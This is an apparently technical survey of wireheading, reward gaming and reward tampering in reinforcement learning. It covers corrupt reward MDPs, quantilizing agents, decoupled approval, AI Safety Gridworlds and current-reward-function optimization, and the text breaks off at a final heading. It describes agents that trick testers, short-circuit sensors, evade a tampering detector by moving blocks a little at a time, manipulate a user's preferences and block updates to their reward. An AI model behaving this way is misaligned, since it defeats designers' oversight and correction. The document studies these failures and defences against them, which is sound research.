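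A real example is also hard to classify. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to keep raising its score by circling and hitting the same targets without finishing the course. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because hitting targets is part of what the game's designers intended. He would be more inclined to call similar behavior wireheading in SimCity, where the score should reflect the many parts of building and running a city. The scoring process is intact in both games, so the behavior is reward gaming, and the designers would have reason to complain whether or not it was also wireheading.

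### Attempts to leave the designer out

Avturchin, a commenter on Armstrong's first post, proposed a definition that mentions no designer: an agent wireheads when it modifies itself to gain direct access to its reward function and sets the reward to its maximum, so that changes in the outside world no longer affect the reward. An observer could check this by changing the world and seeing whether the reward changes. Aslanides's agent meets the definition once it has reached the tile.

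Armstrong replied that an extra assumption is still necessary: that we don't actually want a reward stuck at its maximum. He pointed out that the reward function is part of the world, just as the AI is. A reward counter that reads 1 is a physical state, and somebody could want it. Aslanides, for example, built his tile to demonstrate wireheading, so an agent that ignored the tile and kept collecting reward from the dispenser would have spoiled the demonstration, even though it would have pleased the imaginary designer in the story. avturchin accepted Armstrong's point.

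The proposed definition also fails to cover the tester. An agent that tricks H into pressing the button has not modified itself, and its reward still depends on whether H presses, which is a fact about the outside world. Insensitivity to the world is still useful to identify, but anyone who calls it a fault must also say what the agent was supposed to do.

Another approach defines wireheading by cause and effect. Researchers draw a diagram of a particular set-up, then count it as wireheading if the agent changes the measured value without changing the thing being measured. Armstrong, who has used such definitions himself, considers them correct but limited to the situations in the diagrams. Anyone can check whether one quantity changed and the other didn't, but the verdict depends on what the person who drew the diagram decided the measurement was for. If the diagram shows the inspector's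 button as a measure of good behavior, the trick counts as wireheading even though the designers got what they wanted.

Everitt and colleagues, who also use causal diagrams, write that wireheading and the manipulation of human feedback influence the reward function "in undesirable ways". The diagrams can show that the agent influences its reward function, but whether that influence is undesirable depends on someone's preferences. The same is true of calling a change to the agent's objective "tampering", if the word is meant as a criticism.

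Unlike AIXI, a human addict can fail by a standard of their own, because a person can have conflicting preferences and AIXI has only one objective. Another commenter on Armstrong's first post, Gordon Seidoh Worley, argued that addicts often know what they are doing and choose to feel good because they want to, so to them it "feels like getting what you want". Armstrong mostly agreed, but noted that addicts can at other moments prefer not to have heroin. He added that even with much more minor habits, such as reading the news, he had done things he knew he didn't want to do before, during and after doing them.

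Tom Everitt, the lead author of the reward-tampering paper, asked whether Armstrong's conclusion was analogous to "the stance-dependency of agents and intelligence". The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. For example, one can predict a chess computer's next move by studying the physics of its circuits, considering what its makers designed it to do, or treating it as an agent that wants to win. On this view, whether something is an agent depends partly on whether treating it as one helps predict its behavior. Armstrong answered that the analogy holds "to some extent".

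The analogy is limited because bad predictions can give us a reason to stop treating a thermostat as a chess player, but treating Armstrong's AI as a reward maximizer predicts the trick equally well with the tester and the inspector. Predicting the AI's behavior better would not show us which trick was a failure, because that depends on what the designers want.

### Choosing a different reward on purpose

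With the tester, the designers lose because the agent's reward differs from what they want. But research on the optimal reward problem shows that even when designers can give an agent their own objective as its reward, doing so can be a mistake if the agent has limited abilities.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward an agent learns from and the standard by which someone else evaluates it. They call this standard fitness, by analogy with evolution. For a given agent $A$, the optimal reward function is

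$$r_A^*=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $R_A$ is the set of reward functions that the agent could have, and $\mathcal{E}$ is a distribution over the environments it might face. The history $h$ records what happens when the agent learns in environment $E$ using reward $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The agent learns only from $r$.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty but −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty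 of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best of those based on fitness alone also penalized thirst in this way. The penalty helped the agent learn to drink so that it could eat. Too strong an incentive to drink lowered fitness, because the agent stayed near the water and ate too little.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) replace evolution with a designer. The designer's goals define an objective reward, and the designer then chooses an internal reward for the agent to maximize. Designers usually make the two rewards identical, which Sorg et al. call "confounding" the agent's goals with the designer's.

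They tested the idea on a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid, divided by walls into three corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise. In one version, the bird cannot see a worm until it is on the same square, and it does not remember which corridors it has already searched. It can plan far ahead, but with a poor model of the world.

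The alternative internal reward had two parts. One was for eating, as before. The other was for doing something the bird had not done recently in its current position, and equaled $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since it last took that action there. The researchers searched for the best weights and found 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. They then ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

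| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Maximizes the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Maximizes the best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers which places it has searched | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird given the designer's own reward did far worse than one that moved at random. Planning didn't help it find a worm it couldn't see, and it presumably settled into behavior that rarely led to one. The reward for novelty made the bird keep visiting different places, which partly made up for its lack of memory.

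If the bird with memory sets the standard for what is achievable, the designer-relative shortfall is about 0.115 worms per step with the designer's reward and 0.041 with the internal reward. The bird with the designer's reward shares the designer's objective but lacks the ability to fully achieve it, so it also falls about 0.115 short by its own objective.

In another version, the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The internal reward helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning would. At a depth of 8 or more, the bird could always plan a route to the worm, and no internal reward could improve on the designer's own. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, agents without computational limits gain nothing from a separate reward.

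AIXI would seize the button even though it has no computational limits. This does not contradict the conjecture, because Sorg and colleagues define the designer's goals as a function of the history of actions and observations, and nothing in the grid can falsify an observation. If the bird had a delusion box, it could program the box to show it eating worm after worm, and the function would count each one. The conjecture supports giving a powerful agent the designer's reward only if the agent cannot falsify what that reward depends on.

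The search for an internal reward needs a similar safeguard. Sorg and colleagues could count the worms in their simulation directly, but designers who judged each candidate reward by how often a tester pressed the button might select one that made the agent good at tricking testers.

A difference between the agent's reward and the designer's can therefore help or harm the designer, depending on what the agent does with its reward. The effect can change as the agent becomes more capable. A bird that could see the worm and plan a route to it would probably eat less if its reward still favored novelty so heavily, because it would have reason to wander instead of going straight to the food.

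## Corrupt reward decision processes, where a true reward is stipulated

Sorg and colleagues could measure how well their bird served its designer because they had written the designer's objective into the simulation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) does the same in a general model by giving every situation a true reward alongside the reward the agent observes. It then examines how much true reward an agent can collect without ever seeing it.

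### Two reward functions in one world

The model extends the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states, such as the places a robot can be, and a set of actions. A transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function assigns each state a number, here between 0 and 1. A corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, adds a corruption function $C$:

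$$\mu=\langle \mathcal S,\mathcal A,\mathcal R,T,\dot R,C\rangle,\qquad \hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

$\mathcal S$, $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal R$ are the finite sets of states, actions and possible rewards. The dot marks the true reward and the hat marks the reward the agent observes. In each state, $C$ maps the true reward to the observed reward.

In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. $C$ returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward unchanged everywhere else. The robot chooses its actions based on a history of states, actions and observed rewards, which does not include the true rewards.

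The true reward comes from the designers. In the boat race, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it might be based on the boat's final position or on its finishing time, "depending on the designers' intentions". Despite the word "corrupt", the model doesn't require that anything has interfered with a signal. In a footnote, they point out that one could equally start with two reward functions and define the corruption as the difference between them. A state is then corrupt if the two functions give it different rewards. The lagoon where the boat circles is corrupt in this sense although the score counter is intact, so the model covers reward gaming as well as tampering. As with Armstrong's tester and inspector, which states are corrupt depends on what the designers want.

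The measure of performance is regret:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t)=\max_{\pi'}\dot G_t(\mu,\pi')-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

Here $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$ over $t$ steps. Regret is thus the shortfall in designer-relative reward, taking true reward as the designer's objective. Everitt and colleagues represent the agent's uncertainty with a class $\mathcal M$ of CRMDPs, any of which might be the real one. The worst-case regret is the policy's largest regret across the class.

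### A world and its mirror image

Suppose that the agent has no information about the true reward or the corruption, so that $\mathcal M$ contains every possible combination of the two functions. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,t)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,t)$$

Even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" calls this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimization.

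The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with a mirror image $\mu^-$, in which the designers value everything the other way round:

$$\dot R^-(s)=1-\dot R(s),\qquad C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$$

The new corruption function undoes the reversal before the agent sees anything:

$$C^-_s(\dot R^-(s))=C_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big)=C_s(\dot R(s))=\hat R(s)$$

Both worlds show the same observed reward in every state, and their transitions are the same too. The agent therefore sees the same histories with the same probabilities and behaves identically in both. (Everitt and colleagues write that the worlds agree on the probabilities of histories in general. Strictly, they agree only on the part the agent observes, since the full histories also list true rewards, but the proof needs no more than that.)

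At each step the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so over $t$ steps any policy's totals $G$ and $G^-$ add up to $t$. Let $M$ be the highest total any policy can expect in $\mu$, and $m$ the lowest. The policy that does worst in $\mu$ does best in the mirror world, where it earns $t-m$. The agent's two regrets therefore sum to

$$(M-G)+(t-m-G^-)=M-m$$

At least one of them must be at least $(M-m)/2$, where $M-m$ is the regret of the worst possible policy in $\mu$. Taking the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem.

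Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a robot that can stand in the shower or bake cakes. With some numbers filled in, the pair of worlds might look like this:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A robot that always bakes loses nothing in the original world and 0.6 per step in the mirror world. A robot that always showers has the reverse losses. A robot that divides its time equally loses 0.3 per step in each world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss in both worlds.

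The guarantee gets worse with more states. If $n$ states all show the same reward and the robot can stay in any of them, the designers might value only the state it visits least. The robot spends at most $1/n$ of its time there, so its average regret could be at least $1-1/n$.

More experience won't help the robot, because the two worlds always produce the same data, including observed rewards. They differ only in what the designers wanted. A robot that maximizes observed reward can learn by trial that the shower gives the most of it, and its agent-relative shortfall is then zero in both worlds. The theorem limits only what an agent can learn about someone else's objective from a reward signal. Everitt and colleagues find this result unsurprising, since allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state how the two are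 connected.

### Aiming at true reward and missing it

They next assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, and that at most $q$ of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy world, where the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any state, and where high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5.

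In this world, the RL agent maximizes expected observed reward, while the CR agent maximizes expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues prove that in some classes of easy worlds, both agents have worst-case average regret approaching $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of risky states, even though the CR agent looks much safer. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this regret is close to the worst possible.

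Suppose $n=10$ and the agent can move to any risky state in one step. The observed rewards are $0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$, one for each state, and two of the states are corrupt.

| State | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Kitchen | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Eight other rooms | 0.2 to 0.9 | Same as observed |

The RL agent tries every room and then settles in the shower. Its true reward there is 0.1 per step, but it could have had 1.0 in the kitchen, so its long-run designer-relative shortfall is 0.9 per step. Its observed reward in the shower is 1.0, the highest available, so its long-run agent-relative shortfall is 0. The steps it spent exploring don't affect the long-run average.

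The CR agent sees the same ten numbers and uses its prior to estimate each room's true reward. Unless there is an exact tie, one room has the highest estimate. If the agent considers accurate readings more likely than corrupt ones, that room is the shower. A prior that gives corruption more weight might favor the room that shows 0.9, but the class also contains a world in which that room is the corrupt one. The agent can't check its choice, because a room's own reading is its only evidence about the room.

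The two agents may stand in the same shower forever, but their agent-relative shortfalls differ. The CR agent's objective is true reward, so it falls 0.9 short by its own standard as well as the designers'. It has a false belief about the shower and would leave if it learned the truth, whereas the RL agent could know all about the short circuit and still stay.

This is a worst-case result. For nearly any prior, there is a world in which the CR agent does badly, but the agent may do well if its prior happens to suit the real world. The result also doesn't apply if the designers know exactly how observed reward relates to true reward, because they could then define an uncorrupted reward function, as Everitt and colleagues note.

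### Choosing at random among good rewards

Both agents fail because they commit to a single state, which may be a corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues also study a quantilizing agent, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. It explores, lists every state whose observed reward reaches a threshold $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. In an easy world with $|\mathcal S|$ states, at most $q$ of them corrupt, the right threshold keeps its average regret to at most

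$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06.

They compared the agents in AIXIjs, the software Aslanides had used for his self-modification tile. The gridworld had 25 tiles, one of which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The reward maximizer was Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. It acted at random a tenth of the time. A "softmax" version chose actions at random but favored those with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

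| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in all three worlds. It spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, and the random moves it was forced to make explain most of the 0.08 gap from the maximum of 1. With one goal tile, its true reward was about 0.89 below the 0.9 that the designers could have had.

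A quantilizing agent that chooses uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile should average 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 in the worlds with one, two and four goal tiles. The results with two and four goal tiles are close to these values. With one goal tile they are lower, and far lower at the highest threshold, so a uniform draw doesn't explain them. The results also varied a great deal between runs, as expected when an agent draws a tile once and then stays on it. Random choice limits the damage from corruption, but the agent still can't identify the corrupt tile.

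### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

An agent in an ordinary CRMDP learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it gets no evidence against the reward it observes in the shower. With decoupled feedback, an agent in state $s$ instead receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask a person whether standing in the shower is worth anything. Reports received in a corrupt state can be wrong about any state.

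Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state, it can receive reports about that state either in at least one safe state or in more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. A report received in a safe state is always right. Otherwise, the agent takes a majority vote. Of $2q+1$ reports, at most $q$ are wrong, so at least $q+1$ agree on the truth. For example, if at most one room is corrupt, reports from three rooms are enough.

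Under these conditions the CR agent's average regret falls to zero. The theorem doesn't cover the RL agent, and there is no reason to expect its average regret to do the same. If its objective is still the number on its sensor, it could learn in the kitchen that the shower is worthless and go straight back to the shower.

The agent relies on the designers' assumption that a given state is safe or that the limit $q$ holds, because its own experience can't confirm either. Without such an assumption, the agent can't distinguish a world free of corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. If the designers set $q$ at 1 but people in two of the three rooms share the same mistaken idea about showers, the majority vote gives the wrong answer and the agent has no reason to doubt it. Everitt and colleagues think the assumption is natural for faulty sensors, whose errors depend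 on where the robot is. They suggest that other assumptions would suit an irrational or biased supervisor better.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes instead that the designers supply a distance between states and make two guarantees. True reward never differs between two states by more than the distance between them, and corrupt rewards stand out from the rewards of nearby states. An algorithm discards the states that most violate the distance limit until no violations remain. In one small gridworld, an ordinary learner collected a true reward of 48, while the corrected learner collected 64, the same as a learner that saw true reward directly. The corrected learner needed 57,000 training episodes, against 31,410 for the learner with direct access. The true reward with its sign flipped would also satisfy the distance limit,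 so the limit alone can't identify the true reward. The designers' guarantee about corrupt rewards rules out the flipped version.

### Decoupling in a simulated room

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a platform for studying agents that can interfere with their own feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the platform to test a form of decoupling on neural networks. The agent gathers apples in a three-dimensional room and receives feedback through a pair of blocks, where the distance between them encodes its score. Pushing or throwing a block changes the score the agent receives.

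In their method, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Suppose that moving a block adds 50 points to whatever rating comes back. The 50 points are equally likely to be added to the rating of any action the agent asks about, so on average they don't favor the action that moved the block.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
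|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Supervisor rates the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Supervisor rates a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true reward, which it cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had fired in 98 percent of a separate test agent's episodes, but the agent trained against it learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. Even the agent trained on secure rewards, which gained nothing by disturbing the blocks, did so in 6 percent of episodes, and the decoupled agent disturbed them no more often.

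Uesato and colleagues judge the standard agent by both measures. Its policy "successfully optimizes the given reward function" from the learning algorithm's perspective, but from the designer's it does not optimize the intended signal. Their guarantee for the decoupled agent assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, so it would not cover an agent that persuaded its supervisor to approve of block-throwing in particular. The supervisor in the experiment was a network that had learned from the true rewards, so its ratings reflected the designers' standard.

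### A score the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test worlds a reward function, which the agent observes, and a performance function, which represents what the designers want and is hidden from the agent. The paper calls a task a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical.

In one specification problem, the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, all the plants look watered, though they keep drying out. Two neural-network learners, A2C and Rainbow, learned to use the bucket. In one robustness problem, the agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards nine in ten of its moves tend to be random. Rainbow drank the whisky and ended up with less reward. Drinking the whisky was therefore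 a failure by the agent's own standard as well as the designers', whereas using the bucket was a failure only by the designers' standard.

Leike and colleagues conclude from this difference that an agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem, because doing so gains it reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. They acknowledge that it may seem unfair to evaluate an agent on a function it can't observe, and write that the low performance scores are "not the fault of the agents".

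### When two reward functions can come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when pursuing one reward function could do damage by another. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the values of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if some two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

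In other words, a change of policy can raise one value and lower the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic, the pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no two fixed choices of rooms produce such a conflict. But the pair is still hackable if the robot may also act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5, while cleaning only the attic has a value of 1 on both. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic higher, but the owner prefers the other plan.

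Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any randomized policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. The test is strict because a pair counts as hackable if the two functions could conflict at all, and they stress that hacking won't necessarily happen with such a pair.

The definition is also symmetric. Exchanging the two functions does not change the result, so someone still has to specify which one is the standard. Skalse and colleagues call this symmetry counterintuitive, because they wanted to protect the true reward from the proxy. They describe the two rewards in a CRMDP as "exactly analogous" to their own pair.

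### Whether there is a true reward to find

More recent work also takes a true reward as given. *Correlated Proxies*, a 2024 paper on reward hacking, measures a learned reward by its correlation with the true one. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), the learner receives an arbitrary number with a fixed probability, and otherwise a draw from the true reward distribution. Assuming a true reward is harmless in a simulation, because a researcher wrote it down. Leike and colleagues say that outside simulations, the performance function is only implicit in the behavior the designer wants, and the designer has no access to it either.

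The designers' intent may be incomplete. Suppose the boat's designers never chose between final position and finishing time. The boat might win in 90 seconds by blocking its rivals, or come second in 80 by racing cleanly. Blocking gives a better position but a slower time, so until the designers decide, nobody can say which result falls short. But a boat that circles in the lagoon and never finishes comes last by both measures. The designers can call that a failure without having a single true reward in mind, as long as it is a failure under every reward they would accept.

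Inconsistent intent is harder to accommodate. Suppose three people share a robot and set its priorities by majority vote. One ranks cooking above cleaning above gardening, another cleaning above gardening above cooking, and the third gardening above cooking above cleaning. Majorities then prefer cooking to cleaning, cleaning to gardening, and gardening to cooking. No reward function can represent these majority preferences, because cooking would need a higher reward than itself. The household therefore has no true reward, even though each person in it does, and without a best activity there is no baseline for measuring regret. If all three rank standing in the shower last, they can still agree that the robot shouldn't do that.

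Even a clear and consistent wish may not fit the model. Suppose the designers would rather have a robot divide its time equally between two tenants than serve only one. If time with the tenants earns $a$ and $b$ per step, an equal division earns an average of $(a+b)/2$, which is never more than the larger of $a$ and $b$, so no such reward makes equal division the unique best policy. Adding a record of each tenant's past share to the state would solve this case. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 result by David Abel and others that rewards based only on the current state and action cannot express every ordering of policies.

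The agent may also change what people want. Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and might learn to make the user easier to satisfy. The assistant may then have done very well by the user's later preferences but badly by the earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues want a system that conforms to the user's current preferences and has no incentive to influence them. For a designer who agrees, the true reward is the one the user would have given before the assistant influenced them.

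## Rocks and diamonds, and agents that score outcomes with a function they hold

An agent's reward function can change over time, just as a user's preferences can, so someone has to choose which version to use. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering (revised in 2021), Everitt and colleagues examine agents that evaluate the future with their current reward function, even if they will have a different one later.

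### One diamond and three rocks

Their running example is a small grid with a goal area in one corner. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and the grid holds one diamond and three rocks. At each step the agent observes the reward

$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

In the 2019 version, the two reward parameters start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, which is what the designers want. Each parameter has a tile on the grid, and its value switches between +1 and −1 whenever the agent steps on that tile.

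Suppose the agent steps on the rock tile and then pushes everything into the goal area. Its observed reward is $1\cdot1+1\cdot3=4$ per step. The original function gives the same goal area $1\cdot1+(-1)\cdot3=-2$.

| Plan | Observed reward per step | Score by the original function |
|---|---|---|
| Bring only the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Bring the diamond and the rocks | −2 | −2 |
| Flip the rock parameter, then bring everything | 4 | −2 |

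For an agent that maximizes observed reward, the honest plan falls 3 short and the tampering plan falls 0 short. For the designers, these two shortfalls are swapped.

Tampering takes time, so it yields more reward than fetching the diamond only in a long enough episode. Suppose the agent can put the diamond in place in 5 steps, whereas flipping the parameter and fetching all four objects takes 20 steps and yields no reward until the end. Over $m$ steps, tampering yields $4(m-20)$ and fetching the diamond yields $m-5$, so tampering is better once $m$ exceeds 25. Someone who tested the agent only in 20-step episodes would see it fetch the diamond every time.

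### Three decision rules

At step $k$, a standard reward-maximizing agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)$$

Each future state $S_t$ gets its score from the function in force when that state occurs. Current-reward-function optimization changes one index:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)$$

The agent scores every future state with the reward function it has at step $k$, when it chooses. If each rock counts as −1 today, three rocks in the goal area tomorrow count as −3, even if the rock parameter will be +1 by then. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

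The agent also needs to predict what it will do later, when it will score its plans with whatever function is then in force. The 2021 revision calls an agent "TI-considering" if it takes this into account and "TI-ignoring" if it plans as though it would keep choosing by today's function. TI stands for time-inconsistency, a conflict between what an agent prefers now and what it will prefer later.

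The three rules give these scores per step once the objects are in place:

| Decision rule | Predicted score if it flips the rock parameter | Predicted score if it does not | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximization | 4 | 1 | To tamper |
| Current function, with foresight | −2 | 1 | To protect the function |
| Current function, without foresight | 1 | 1 | None |

The agent with foresight predicts that it would fetch the rocks if the parameter were flipped, and it scores that outcome with its current function. By that function, it would lose three points per step whether it flipped the parameter itself or somebody else did, so it has reason to avoid tampering and to prevent others from doing it.

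The agent without foresight predicts that it will fetch only the diamond in either case. It won't detour to the rock tile, but it will walk over the tile if it lies on the shortest route to the diamond. One step later, its current function rewards rocks, and the agent starts fetching them. By its original function, it loses three points per step. This can happen without any false belief, because the agent's rule maximizes the score of a hypothetical future in which its function never changes.

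This accident shows that the agent-relative shortfall depends on which moment's reward function is used to calculate it. The function from before the flip scores the outcome at −2, and the function from after it scores the same outcome at 4. AIXI avoids this ambiguity because its decision rule stays the same throughout. Everitt and colleagues treat each step's decision as made by a separate agent with its own reward function. These successive agents can work against each other. For example, earlier agents might push rocks into the goal area, and later ones might clear them out to make room for diamonds.

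All of this describes optimal planners. For practical learning algorithms, Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions it actually takes, may behave like the agent with foresight. Q-learning, which learns the value of acting optimally from the next step on, may behave like the agent without foresight.

### What a causal diagram can rule out

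The argument for the table's last column uses causal influence diagrams. These have a node for each of the agent's decisions, each reward, and whatever lies between them, with solid arrows for causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through that thing to a reward.

The standard agent's action affects the next reward parameter, which affects the next reward. Under current-reward-function optimization this chain disappears, because future rewards depend on today's parameter, which the agent's action cannot change. With foresight, a longer chain remains. The action affects the next parameter, which affects the next action, which affects the state that today's function will score. This chain gives the agent its reason to keep the function as it is. Without foresight, the agent plans as if today's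 function also governed the next action, so no chain through the parameter is left.

An arrow only permits an influence, so a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. The proof also depends on the missing arrows, each of which is an assumption about the world. Everitt and colleagues state three. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also carry no information about how the world works, or an agent with foresight might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. This assumption is unnecessary for the agent without foresight. Finally, the function must score states of the world and not the settings of later functions. A function that gave a point for every step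 on which the rock parameter is +1 would give the agent a reason to flip that parameter.

### The line between the task and the reward parameters

Both versions of current-reward-function optimization need someone to divide the world into a state $S$ and a parameter $\Theta^R$. The grid contains no such division, and the agent can walk on the parameter tiles like any other squares. Everitt and colleagues point out that in an ordinary MDP nobody can determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Designers supply the division when they give the agent query access, which is a function it can apply to imagined states.

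The result depends on where they draw the line. Let $d$ and $r$ be the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area, and suppose the designers count the two tiles as part of the state. The function they hand over is then

$$f(d,r,\theta_d,\theta_r)=\theta_d\,d+\theta_r\,r$$

This function never changes, because the parameters are now among its inputs. An agent that scores the future with its current function can flip the rock tile, bring in all four objects and score itself 4. In the original design, the agent's function is $f(d,r,1,-1)$, with the parameters fixed at their present values, so the same plan scores −2. Both agents follow the same rule on the same grid, but tampering is a loss only for the one whose designers took the tiles out of the state.

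On the grid, the right division between reward function and world is easy to see because the function consists of two numbers. It is less obvious in a system that learns its reward function from people. The opinions of the person who gives feedback could count as part of the function or as part of the world, and in the second case the agent has another way to raise its score, which is to change those opinions. Everitt and colleagues observe that the reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, so designers can easily give the agent a copy. The relation between the world and the agent's sensors is much harder to write down and is usually outside the designers' control.

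### Changing the objective to match reality

In the 2019 version, Everitt and colleagues describe reward tampering as changing the objective to match reality, when the agent should be changing reality to match the objective. If all three rocks are already in the goal area, the score is −3. The agent could push them out, or it could step on the rock tile, which changes the score to +3 without moving any rocks.

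An observer can identify the second act as tampering without knowing whether anybody wants diamonds. The observer must know which function was in force before the act and how the designers separated the function from the world, but doesn't need a true reward. Armstrong's definition of wireheading requires more, because it depends on what people intended to measure.

Changing an objective to match reality isn't always wrong, though. Someone who comes home to a cool room, finds it pleasant and turns the thermostat down to the present temperature has done this, and nobody would object. The original setting on the grid might also be a mistake, as it is in the 2021 revision. There, the function starts by rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds, and a tile representing the user resets both parameters to the values the designers intended. If the diamond is already in the goal area, for a score of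 −1, and the agent steps on both parameter tiles, it changes its objective to match reality and also gives itself exactly the function its designers wanted.

The 2021 revision defines tampering differently. Designers hope the implemented function will come to match the intended one under certain conditions, and they rely on those conditions holding. The agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of them fail. On the grid, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the parameter tiles. This definition does contain a criticism, because the agent has disrupted something its designers relied on, but applying it requires asking the designers what that was.

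The definitions differ on an agent that walks around the user to keep its old function. The agent hasn't changed its objective to match anything, but it has broken one of the designers' conditions, and Everitt and colleagues count preventing an update as a form of reward tampering.

### Functions over whole histories

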